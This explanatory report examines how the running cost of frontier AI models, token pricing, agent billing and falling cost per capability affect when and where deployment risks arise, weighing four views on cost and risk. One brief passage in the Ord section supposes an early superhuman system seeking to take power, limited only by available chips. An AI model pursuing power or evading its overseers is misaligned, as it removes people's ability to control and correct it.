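# How the cost of running frontier AI models affects when and where deployment risks arise

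## What it costs to run a model, and how cost could affect risk

Running a trained AI model, which engineers call inference, costs money every time because each answer uses specialised chips and electricity. The user, the provider or an investor has to pay for this. Cost therefore helps determine how widely a model runs, who runs it and when, and so how much harm it could do. The effect is hard to judge because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast, while the best performance available at a given moment has stayed expensive. That performance comes from frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given date. In late 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

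### Training and inference

Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) using large amounts of data. A developer pays for it once per model and can spread the expense over every later use. If a training run costs $1 billion, that comes to ten cents a task over 10 billion tasks, or one cent a task over 100 billion. The cost per task of inference (running the model) does not fall with use in this way, because each task takes about as much computation as earlier tasks like it.

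Anyone who obtains a model without paying for its training pays only for inference. This includes users of open-weight models, because the developer has published the parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Developers can also shift expense from training to inference through inference scaling, which improves results by using more computation each time a model is used. Users then pay part of the cost of high performance with every task.

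### Tokens and their prices

Providers measure use in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF is about 125,000. Companies quote a separate price per million tokens for each kind of token. OpenAI calculates a charge by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by the rate for that kind and adding the results.

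Input tokens are the instructions, documents and earlier conversation that the model processes. Output tokens are the ones it generates, and they cost five times as much on both companies' current frontier models. Many models also generate reasoning tokens as they work through a problem before answering. These count as output, so a user can pay for thousands of tokens to get a one-line answer.

Much of the input to a model is text that it processed a moment earlier. The provider can keep the results of that work in a cache and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), a study of coding agents' bills, accordingly separates uncached input, at full price, from cache writes, which the provider stores for later at a different rate, and cache reads, which it supplies from the store at a discount. The prices per million tokens in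 late 2026, from Anthropic's list and from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, were:

| Model | Uncached input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $10.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10.00 |

The cache-write prices here are for each company's cheapest option, which stores text for five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. Both companies had just cut the price of their top model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the previous version, Fable 5.1, at $10 for input and $50 for output. Anthropic's 20% cut took effect on 9 November, and the new prices were still in effect on 1 December. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-6.2 Astra by the same 20% on 17 November and lowered its cache-read price from $1.00 to $0.40,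 according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

### Why an agent's bill grows with the length of its work

An agent is a model running in a loop. A program gives the model a task. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the program carries it out and returns the result. Each pass through the loop is called a turn. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the program resends the whole transcript every turn, plus the newest result.

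Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, set out the arithmetic. A token that enters the transcript at turn 5 of 100 costs something again at each of the 95 turns that follow. If the transcript starts with C tokens and every turn adds a further a tokens, then over T turns the model processes

total input = C × T + a × T(T − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns, so an agent that works twice as long can process nearly four times as much.

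Caching reduces this growth but doesn't eliminate it. Kumar and Pandey reconstructed 600 published coding sessions and calculated that, with near-ideal caching, 98.6% of input tokens would come from the cache. Charging all input tokens at full price would overstate the bill about sevenfold. Even so, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, compared with 4% for the average size of tool results. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) reports a similar reliance on caching in billing records from real sessions, where cache reads make up 94.75% of all tokens and output 0.36%, or about 260 cached tokens for each token generated.

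Agents therefore use far more tokens than chatbots. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems, and the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Costs were also hard to predict. On the same problem, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens. When the researchers asked the models to predict their own usage, all the models underestimated it. Customers pay for failed runs too, and spending more did not reliably lead to success. Accuracy levelled off in the more expensive runs, where agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

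### One bill in full

Take a coding session of 100 turns on Claude Fable 5.2. That is an ordinary length, since the median in Kumar and Pandey's four groups of sessions ran from 60 turns to 134. The session opens with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each turn the model generates 1,000 tokens, half of them reasoning that the program then drops from the transcript, and a tool returns 500. The transcript thus grows by 1,000 tokens a turn, and at list prices the bill is:

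| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, first time processed | 119,000 | $0.95 | $1.19 |
| Input, processed again | 6,831,000 | $54.65 | $1.37 |
| Output, including reasoning | 100,000 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Total | 7,050,000 | $59.60 | $6.56 |

Caching cuts the bill to about a ninth if the cache never expires. If the user pauses long enough before the last turn for it to expire, storing the whole transcript again adds about $1.16. Doubling the session to 200 turns multiplies the uncached bill by 3.3, to $199.20, and the cached bill by 2.3, to $14.93.

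At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the same tokens would cost $7.92 with caching, a fifth more than on Fable 5.2. The two models have identical headline prices, so the whole difference comes from the price of cache reads. On GPT-6.2 Sol, the session would cost $1.98. Two models seldom use the same number of tokens for the same job, so these comparisons show only the effect of price.

Output makes up 61% of the cached bill, whereas Bai and colleagues found that input drives the cost of agents even with caching. Prices have changed since the models they tested came out. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of those eight models, a cache read costs a tenth of the normal input price, but on Fable 5.2 it costs a fortieth. If cache reads cost a tenth of the input price, input would make up 62% of this bill.

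### Four amounts that people call "cost"

People often conflate different amounts when they argue about what AI costs. The provider's cost is what the company spends on chips, power and staff to serve a request. Outsiders rarely know this cost, and the list price, which the company publishes, is a poor guide to it because the company may sell below cost to win customers, or well above it to recover what it spent on training. For example, OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from 1 March. The expense of serving the model is unlikely to double overnight on a date that the company chose in advance.

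The price a provider charges per token depends on the terms as well as the model. Anthropic halves its rates for batches of work that can wait, doubles them for a faster service, adds 10% for processing that stays in the United States, and negotiates discounts with some customers. Caching affects the price more than any of these terms. In the 100-turn session, the average price is 93 cents per million tokens, far below the advertised $8 and $40.

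The cost per task is the number of tokens used on one piece of work, including retries, multiplied by their prices. This cost matters most for most questions about risk, and the price per token is a poor predictor of it. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's own figures for FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code changes are good enough to merge into real projects. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting, which limits how much work the model does. Opus 5.5 has half the price per token, but it cost $12.82 per task at its top setting for a nearly identical score. At its own top setting, Fable averaged $44.70 per task and scored lower than at a cheaper setting.

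Two models with the same headline price can differ widely in cost per task. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found them level on its Intelligence Index, but Astra cost about 40% as much as Fable per task, even though its cache reads were four times as expensive. Failures also widen the gap between price and cost. If a run costs $6 and works half the time, each success costs $12 on average.

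Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average cost of $26.54 per index task for Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, measured at the model's launch in November. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the index combines nine sets of tests, ranging from 3,000 factual questions to 91 office assignments that end in finished files. The two sets of plain questions make up nearly two thirds of the runs but only a quarter of the weight, so long tasks count for more in the average than their share of the runs. The figure is reasonable for demanding work at the highest setting but much too high for everyday use.

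### Cheaper capability, costly frontier

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. This is a fall in the cost of a fixed capability, meaning the lowest cost of reaching a set level of performance at a given date. Developers lower this cost by serving models more efficiently and by distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on the index as a whole, but it may not match it on every skill the index covers. On a separate index of coding agents, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6.2 Sol three points below its predecessor.

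At the frontier, the cost per task can rise even when some token prices fall. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) reports Artificial Analysis's finding that Fable 5.1 cost a fifth more per task than Fable 5, despite a 75% cut in the price of cache reads. Its successor, Fable 5.2, was the most expensive of the 73 models in its comparison group, at $26.54. The newer models cost more because they do far more work per task. Fable 5.2 generated 275 million output tokens on the index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models. High list prices do not explain the difference, since Anthropic's Opus 4.1, a leading model of 2025, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, nearly twice as much as Fable 5.2.

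Some buyers already find the best model too expensive for the job. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks are not worth the price of Fable 5.2, and they expect the gap to widen with later models. Whether a task is worth the price depends partly on the cost ratio, which is the cost of running an AI on the task divided by what a person would be paid to do it.

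### From cost to risk

Deployment risk is the chance that a model in use causes harm through error, misuse or its own misbehaviour. Anthropic warns that people could misuse a model as capable as Fable 5.2 to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and it diverts many queries on those subjects to less capable models. Cost can change the size of this risk by affecting how many copies of a model run, who can pay to run them, and how soon they can do so.

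At list prices, $1 million buys about 150,000 of the 100-turn sessions on Fable 5.2 and about 500,000 on GPT-6.2 Sol. If one session in 10,000 did serious damage, there would be about 15 incidents on Fable 5.2 and 50 on GPT-6.2 Sol. But a cheaper model may fail more or less often than a more expensive one, and low prices also make it affordable to have a second model check the first one's work.

Most people in rich countries could afford one task at $26.54, but ten thousand attempts at that price cost $265,400, which only an organisation or a wealthy individual could spend. A high price is therefore a weak barrier to a single use and a stronger one to large-scale use. Developers can also restrict access by vetting users. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, at the same list price, but only to cybersecurity and life-science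 users it has vetted.

The timing of a risk depends on the affordability delay, the time between a capability's first appearance at any price and the date when a given group can afford it. A customer who could already pay GPT-6 Astra's price in September had no delay, while one who could spend only 15% as much per task waited less than three months for a model with the same index score.

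## Four views of what running costs do to risk

People who study the cost of running AI disagree about how it affects risk. Some expect high costs to give society time to study a powerful capability before it spreads. Others think prices fall too fast for the delay to last. A third view is that high costs put the best AI in the hands of a few, and a fourth is that price has little influence on how fast institutions adopt AI. A person can hold more than one of these views. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the University of Oxford, has argued that high costs give society time and warned that they could concentrate power.

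### High costs buy time

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines what would follow if most further AI progress came from inference scaling, which means using more computation to answer each question. Until about 2024, developers improved models mainly through pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Then, Ord recounts, reports from the leading companies suggested that models much bigger than OpenAI's GPT-4 brought only modest practical gains, perhaps because good text was running out. At about the same time, OpenAI announced o1, a model whose score on a hard mathematics test rose with the amount of computation it used on each question.

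On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord compares pre-training to paying for an employee's education, and inference scaling to giving the employee 100 or 1,000 minutes for a report that would otherwise get ten. The employer pays for the education once but pays for the extra time on every report. By the estimates Ord uses, ten times as much inference can improve performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, although the gains often level off after a few such tenfold increases.

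The first consequence of higher running costs is that a developer can run fewer copies of a model. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which the developer can use to run the model once training ends. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that these chips could run millions of copies at once. The number of copies limits how much the model can do on the day it is ready. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the original number 100 times more slowly. Either way, the amount of AI work done each day falls by a factor of 100.

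Ord concludes that such a model could take on only 1% as many tasks as an equally powerful model that owed its ability to pre-training. His own figures imply a smaller gap, because more pre-training also makes a model more expensive to run. When developers use ten times as much training computation, they usually make the model about three times larger, which roughly triples the computation per token. A 100-fold increase in inference improves ability as much as a 10-fold to 100-fold increase in pre-training, which would make the model three to ten times larger. The inference-scaled model could therefore do roughly 3% to 10% as many tasks as its pre-trained equal.

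The same reasoning applies to price. Under the old pattern, the first AI to match people at some job might have cost much less than their wages. Companies would then have deployed it immediately, and its developer could have spent the profits on chips to run more copies, which would have earned more profits. Each tenfold increase in inference can raise the cost of use by up to ten times, which weakens this feedback loop. For a while, the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they match. Ord concedes that "human-level" is a loose term, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and trails them at others, but its cost can still be compared with wages one job at a time.

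In the 80,000 Hours interview, he contrasts a system that does human-level work for ten cents an hour with one that does it for $10,000 an hour. Companies would try to shift all kinds of jobs to the cheap system, while the expensive one might change little at first. New groups of users would adopt the expensive system as its price fell to $5,000, then $2,000, then $1,000, so its release date would matter less than how quickly it got cheaper.

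Safety researchers could use the interval to study a system's motivations before it is widely deployed, and governments could see the system for themselves. Ord suggests that a six-hour demonstration of superhuman AI before the United Nations General Assembly might be worth paying for at $1 million an hour. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that if an early superhuman system wanted to take power, the world would not have enough chips to run the copies it needed.

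Both men acknowledge that this kind of preview has limits. Money alone can't produce a model from many years ahead. A model that reasons for ten times longer tends to become incoherent unless its developer has trained it to reason at that length, which takes time and effort. Later systems may also have a different design, so what researchers learn from an expensive early model may not apply to the cheap one that reaches the public.

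High running costs also reduce what a thief gains by stealing a model's parameters, because the thief gets the benefit of the developer's spending on pre-training for free but still has to pay for inference. People who download open-weight models have to pay for it too. They need ten or 100 times as many chips to get the best performance, so publishing the weights spreads the capability less widely. Ord makes an exception for misuse that needs only a few very good answers, since someone could afford to spend heavily on those.

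### If the computation goes into training

All of these effects depend on developers using the extra inference to serve customers. Developers can also use it in training, which reverses much of Ord's case for delay.

One way is to have a model reason at length about problems with checkable answers, keep its best solutions, and pre-train the next model on them. This could relieve the shortage of good text and restart the older kind of progress. A more powerful method is to improve a model's answers by letting it use far more inference, train a new model to match their quality without the extra inference, and then repeat the process with the new model.

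DeepMind used this method for its Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. It started with a network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and combined it with a search algorithm that ran the network thousands of times for each move. The combination played better than the network alone but needed much more computation. After 25,000 games between two such players, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had selected, then used the improved network in the next round of search. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none.

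After 40 days its rating with search was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about professional standard. Training had therefore made professional-level play possible with little compute, but play far above the human level still needed compute-intensive search. A similar process in language models might make part of a new capability cheaper to run and leave the rest expensive.

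If it worked fully, the first human-level systems could be cheap from the start, with no period of high prices before their wide use. The public might also get less warning. A company could greatly improve its internal models without telling anyone, and the European Union's rules for the most capable models require oversight only once a company puts a model on the market. Ord therefore recommends that governments require companies to disclose what their systems can currently do and how they plan to improve them.

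When he wrote, Ord did not know whether the method would work for language models. Progress might stop after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model. He expected developers to use inference in both training and deployment, and cited reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on the output of many runs of o1. The more ability a developer moves into the model itself, the less time high prices provide.

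### The delay is short

A capability that is expensive at first may not stay expensive for long. Jean-Stanislas Denain argued this in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. He was answering an essay in which Ord discussed reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Ord argued that it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for more inference to get the benefit.

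Denain accepts much of this, since harder tasks often take more steps. But he objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. These models show what each new capability cost at launch, but not how that cost changed afterwards.

His example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get roughly 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million. The number of tokens fell more than eightfold, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

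Denain estimates very roughly that the cost of doing a given task with AI falls by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because smaller models come to match older large ones, reasoning becomes more concise and chips improve. He imagines an AI that can perfectly reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

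This gives a simple formula for the affordability delay. If the cost falls by a constant factor each year, then

delay in years = log(launch cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ log(yearly factor)

| Launch cost as a multiple of what the buyer can pay | Delay if costs fall fivefold a year | Delay if costs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 1,000 | 4.3 years | 3.0 years |

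The delay before a given buyer can afford a new capability grows much more slowly than the capability's launch cost. If the launch cost is ten times higher, the delay is only 12 to 17 months longer. A system that starts at $10,000 an hour would reach $10 an hour in 3 to 4.3 years. That is enough time to complete a research project, but perhaps too little to pass a law or negotiate an international agreement.

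Ord allows for falling costs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which came before Denain's essay, Wiblin suggested a tenfold fall each year as a rough upper figure. Ord replied that such falls can't continue forever, and that costs could reach a floor while the system was still too expensive for almost all tasks. Denain sees a similar possibility, since models below some size may not work as capable general agents however well developers train them. Distilled models also tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the fall for real work. Denain adds, crediting the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that launch costs matter relative to what people would charge for the same task.

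Denain and Ord also disagree about how much reinforcement learning can achieve. Ord bases his estimate on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, 100 times as much inference raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half as large, and such gains rise with the logarithm of computation. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take 10,000 (100 × 100) times as much reinforcement learning.

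Denain thinks there is too little evidence for such a figure. OpenAI's charts contain few points and have no numbers on their horizontal axes. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study, at a much smaller scale, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from the same increase in computation. If reinforcement learning works better than Ord calculated, new capabilities will arrive sooner, whatever they cost at launch.

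Denain writes about the economics of AI progress, but his argument also matters for safety, because it implies that high prices prevent wide use of a particular capability for only a few years. Developers keep producing new capabilities, and each one may be expensive at first, so at any moment there may be some things that AI can do only for people with a great deal of money.

### High costs concentrate capability

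A few people can use a capability before most can afford it. Ord's first essay on the subject, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), recalls Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the poorest American drink the same Coca-Cola. AI was similar for a time, when a $20 monthly subscription bought the best system available at any price. Inference scaling ended that equality, because a user can now spend 1,000 times the normal amount on one hard problem and get a better answer. OpenAI soon introduced a tier at ten times the price of its ordinary subscription.

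Developers have an advantage over any customer because they can run their models at cost, including unreleased ones. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this worried him more than inequality among paying customers. A company or its home country's government might use a million times the normal inference on something important to it, and nobody outside would know.

Ord's rough figures support his worry. He puts the training text for a model of GPT-4's size at 10 trillion tokens and a typical answer at 1,000 tokens. An answer with a million times as much inference would use a billion tokens, only one ten-thousandth of the training total. Someone monitoring the company's total computation would probably miss it. At Fable 5.2's list price for output, a billion tokens would cost an outside customer $40,000. A large company could easily afford that, though the model would need to have been trained to make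 use of so much inference.

Other writers make a broader political argument. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, warns of a country in which justice, opportunity and self-government go to those with the largest AI budgets. He takes the courts as an example. Landlords win because they usually have lawyers and tenants usually don't. In US deportation cases, having a lawyer lowers the chance of removal by 35 percentage points. Frazier expects unequal access to AI to widen such gaps. Tom Wheeler adds in his Brookings Institution essay, *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access.

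Wheeler's claim seems to conflict with Denain's evidence, since everyone benefits when the cost of a fixed capability falls. Whether both can be right depends on what people want from AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account. It compares a developer that keeps increasing its spending with one whose budget stays fixed. Better chips and algorithms make effective computation grow exponentially for both, but it grows faster for the first.

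Suppose that both start with C₀ units of effective computation, which grows by a factor of a each year for the smaller developer and by a larger factor b for the bigger one. P(C) is the performance that C units of computation produce. After t years, the gap between them is

gap = P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

If the gap shrinks to zero over time for every choice of a, b and C₀, the researchers call the measure of performance "meek", because developers with small budgets eventually catch up. Otherwise they call it "mighty". They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit, though one takes longer. A measure with no upper limit is almost always mighty. If its growth is regular enough, it is meek only when it grows more slowly than log log C, which rises by less than one when C increases from a million to a trillion.

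The same progress can therefore look like convergence or divergence. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to make fewer mistakes between checks. Performance on this measure can't exceed 100%, and a cheap model eventually comes close enough. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project at an acceptable failure rate. Project length has no obvious limit, so this engineer continues to benefit from a more expensive model.

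The second engineer's goal resembles the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If a task has n independent steps and the model fails at each with probability ε, its chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)ⁿ. This equals 50% when n is about 0.69 ÷ ε, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks ten times as long.

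In the following invented example, both developers reduce their error rates, and the one with the larger budget does so faster:

| | Error per step | Success on a 10-step task | Steps completed at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, small budget | 1% | 90.4% | 69 |
| Early, large budget | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 |
| Later, small budget | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 |
| Later, large budget | 0.001% | 99.99% | 69,314 |

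The gap between the two models on the short task falls from 8.6 percentage points to one, but the ratio of the task lengths they can complete rises from ten to 100. In the later period, a buyer who needs only short tasks has little reason to pay for the larger model, while one who wants to automate a year-long project has more reason than before.

When success depends on rank instead of quality, the rich can have an advantage even if performance converges. A chess program on a cheap phone can beat the world champion, so anyone who wants to defeat a human player has enough computation. But in a match between two programs, an advantage in computation can still decide the result. Fogelson and colleagues call rewards that depend on rank positional, and give the example of a government contract that goes to the best model, however small its lead. Similarly, in Frazier's court cases, a tenant whose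 AI improves tenfold gains little if the landlord's improves more.

Economists raise a related concern about concentration among AI developers. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra find economies of scale in the computing power, data and talent that go into large models. They warn that these could leave the market with few companies, and that this concentration could become an unprecedented accumulation of power as AI grows more capable. According to Fogelson and colleagues, that power might let the owners of the most computing capacity set the terms on which others use the best AI, block uses that would hurt the owners, and keep much of the profit.

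Inference scaling may make it harder for one AI developer to dominate the market, even as it increases inequality among users. Software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy, so a market leader can undercut its rivals and take most of the sales. Ord thinks inference costs make AI more like manufacturing hammers, where the producer pays to make each one. In his report, he suggests that smaller companies could find it easier to compete. In the interview, Wiblin suggests that more of the profit could then go to chipmakers. Even if many AI companies compete, they could still sell their best service only to the rich.

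The case for lasting concentration is weakest where extra spending stops helping. According to Fogelson and colleagues, more inference on a given task usually improves results predictably at first, then brings diminishing gains. If a user lets a model try a problem many times and can recognise a correct answer, the chance of success rises towards a ceiling of 100%. Even the time horizon, which has no theoretical limit, has shown sharply diminishing returns to inference. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), an earlier paper they build on, reaches a similar result under the assumption that inference can substitute for training. Exponential growth in spending on inference then brings the same diminishing returns as exponential growth in spending on training.

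Those results compare budgets for a single task. A rich actor can also use its money to run more copies on more tasks, a case that Fogelson and colleagues leave open and that may matter more for risk. A cyberattack on 10,000 companies needs no more skill per target than an attack on one, but it needs far more inference. The theory also describes the long run. On many measures where the gap eventually closes, it grows first, and the period of inequality could last long enough for those ahead to secure their position. However, spending on computation can keep growing exponentially only while revenue grows fast enough to pay for it.

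### Price is not the main constraint

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the models. This is a reason to doubt the assumption, shared by the first three views, that affordability largely determines when people use AI. The essay also announces STABL, a non-profit research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society.

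Kapoor and colleagues take seriously both AI's potential to transform society and the obstacles to that transformation. They explain their position with a chart whose two axes show how seriously people take each. Many heads of AI companies score high on potential and low on obstacles, because they expect superintelligent systems to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption, so they concentrate on slowing the improvement of the models. People in the opposite corner of the chart treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit them.

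Medicine is their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If a drug takes two years of laboratory research and eight years of trials and approval, AI that did all the laboratory work instantly and for free would cut the total from ten years to eight. Making the same AI cheaper could not shorten this further. A regulator who accepted computer simulations in place of some tests might save years. Kapoor and colleagues treat finding such an obstacle as the start of the analysis, and want to know whether institutions can safely remove it.

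Other obstacles in their essay also have little to do with the price of inference. They object to bans on legal advice from AI, and they write that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. In both cases the technology may be good and cheap enough for wide use, but law or public opinion holds it back. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but still count as "normal" technologies in their sense.

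Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. AI has improved rapidly on the checkable tasks, which make up most tests of its ability to do AI research. When the team had frontier agents do open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. An organisation that needs such work gains little from a lower price until the quality improves, and it must also pay someone to judge the work.

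Sufficiently capable AI could remove the obstacles itself, for example by designing better trials, persuading regulators or running companies that compete with slower ones. This is most plausible where the slow step is thinking, writing or calculation, and less so where doctors have to watch patients for years to see whether a treatment is safe, or where the law requires a human decision.

Kapoor and colleagues still want a broad set of defences against risk, with much more work on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not rely on keeping the models from people who would misuse them. Their reasoning also suggests that slow institutions protect people unevenly. A hospital may take years to approve a new system, but criminals do not need approval, so price may be one of the few obstacles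 they face.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on how fast the cost of a fixed capability falls and whether it reaches a floor, both of which researchers can at least partly measure. If the cost falls tenfold a year without stopping, a buyer facing a price 1,000 times too high has to wait only three years. If it stops falling while the system still costs more than human labour, Ord's period of study could last much longer.

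A capability's launch price matters as much as how quickly that price falls. If the capability costs less than the equivalent human work at launch, its price won't delay widespread use, however slowly it falls afterwards. The launch price depends partly on how developers use their computation. If they use inference mainly to train better models, new capabilities could launch at low prices, and the strongest could stay inside the companies that made them.

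Whether high prices concentrate power depends on how much a larger budget buys. If extra inference soon stops improving results, a rich user has a brief and modest advantage on any one task. The advantage lasts longer if results keep improving, if success means beating a rival, or if the user can profit by running very many copies of the model. The concentration of power also depends on who, including the developers, has access to the best models at each price.

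One can test Kapoor and colleagues' position by looking at how long organisations that can already afford to use AI for important work wait to do so, and why. If they wait mainly because of approval, liability and reliability, cheaper inference will do little to speed them up. If they adopt AI soon after it becomes cheaper than their staff, price matters more than Kapoor and colleagues suppose. The answer may differ between a hospital and a software company.

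How much a high price deters misuse depends mainly on how many runs an attacker needs, since it does far less to stop a few attempts than a large campaign.

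## How fast a given level of capability gets cheaper

Estimates of how fast the cost of a fixed level of capability falls range from about 40% to more than 90% a year. Work that costs $100 today would cost $36 in two years at the slower rate and about 60 cents at the faster one. The estimates use overlapping records of prices and test scores but differ in what they hold constant.

### The cheapest route to a set score

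Because of inference scaling, one model can have many scores on the same test, each at a different cost. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that testers commonly report the score at the point where further spending stops helping much. That hides the cost. The alternative is to fix a target score and find the lowest spending that reaches it. If s(x) is the score that a model gets by spending x, the cost of a target score s* is

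x = s⁻¹(s*)

The cost of a fixed capability on a given date is the lowest price at which any model then on sale can reach a chosen score. A model that can't reach the score at any price has no finite cost.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks this minimum on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The minimum fell about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall each year. The full analysis is in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), whose measured series starts in 2023. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to late 2021.

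One of Roodman and Bye's examples is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye put the fall in cost at 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is far above their average rate.

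The example is extreme partly because models had only recently reached 75% in January 2025, and costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new. At first they fall 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later they fall 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slowed evenly between those two points, costs would fall about 350-fold over the two years, twice as much as with a constant 13-fold annual fall. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors match it. The method may also exaggerate the early drop, because the first model to pass a threshold is often built to set records at almost any cost, and a model designed to be cheap can follow soon after.

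The rate also differs between subjects. Costs fell 39–43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year) on puzzles based on games and 50–52% a quarter (16- to 19-fold a year) on mathematics problems. Costs can also fall in jumps. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of reaching a set score on the FrontierMath problems changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026. Anyone who planned around the yearly average would have expected a steady fall and anticipated neither the flat period nor the sudden drop.

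### A regression on benchmark bills

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead calculated what it costs to run a whole benchmark once. For each model, they multiplied the lowest price any provider offered by the number of tokens the model had used in published test runs. They took old prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They first released their results in November 2025 and revised them in March 2026.

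The group did this for GPQA Diamond, for a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. When a model's price changed, the group counted the new price as a separate data point. GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 points from 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified had the least, with 21 points from 19 models.

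The regression estimates how the bill changes over time among models with the same score:

log(priceᵢₜ) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(scoreᵢ) + β₂ × t + εᵢₜ

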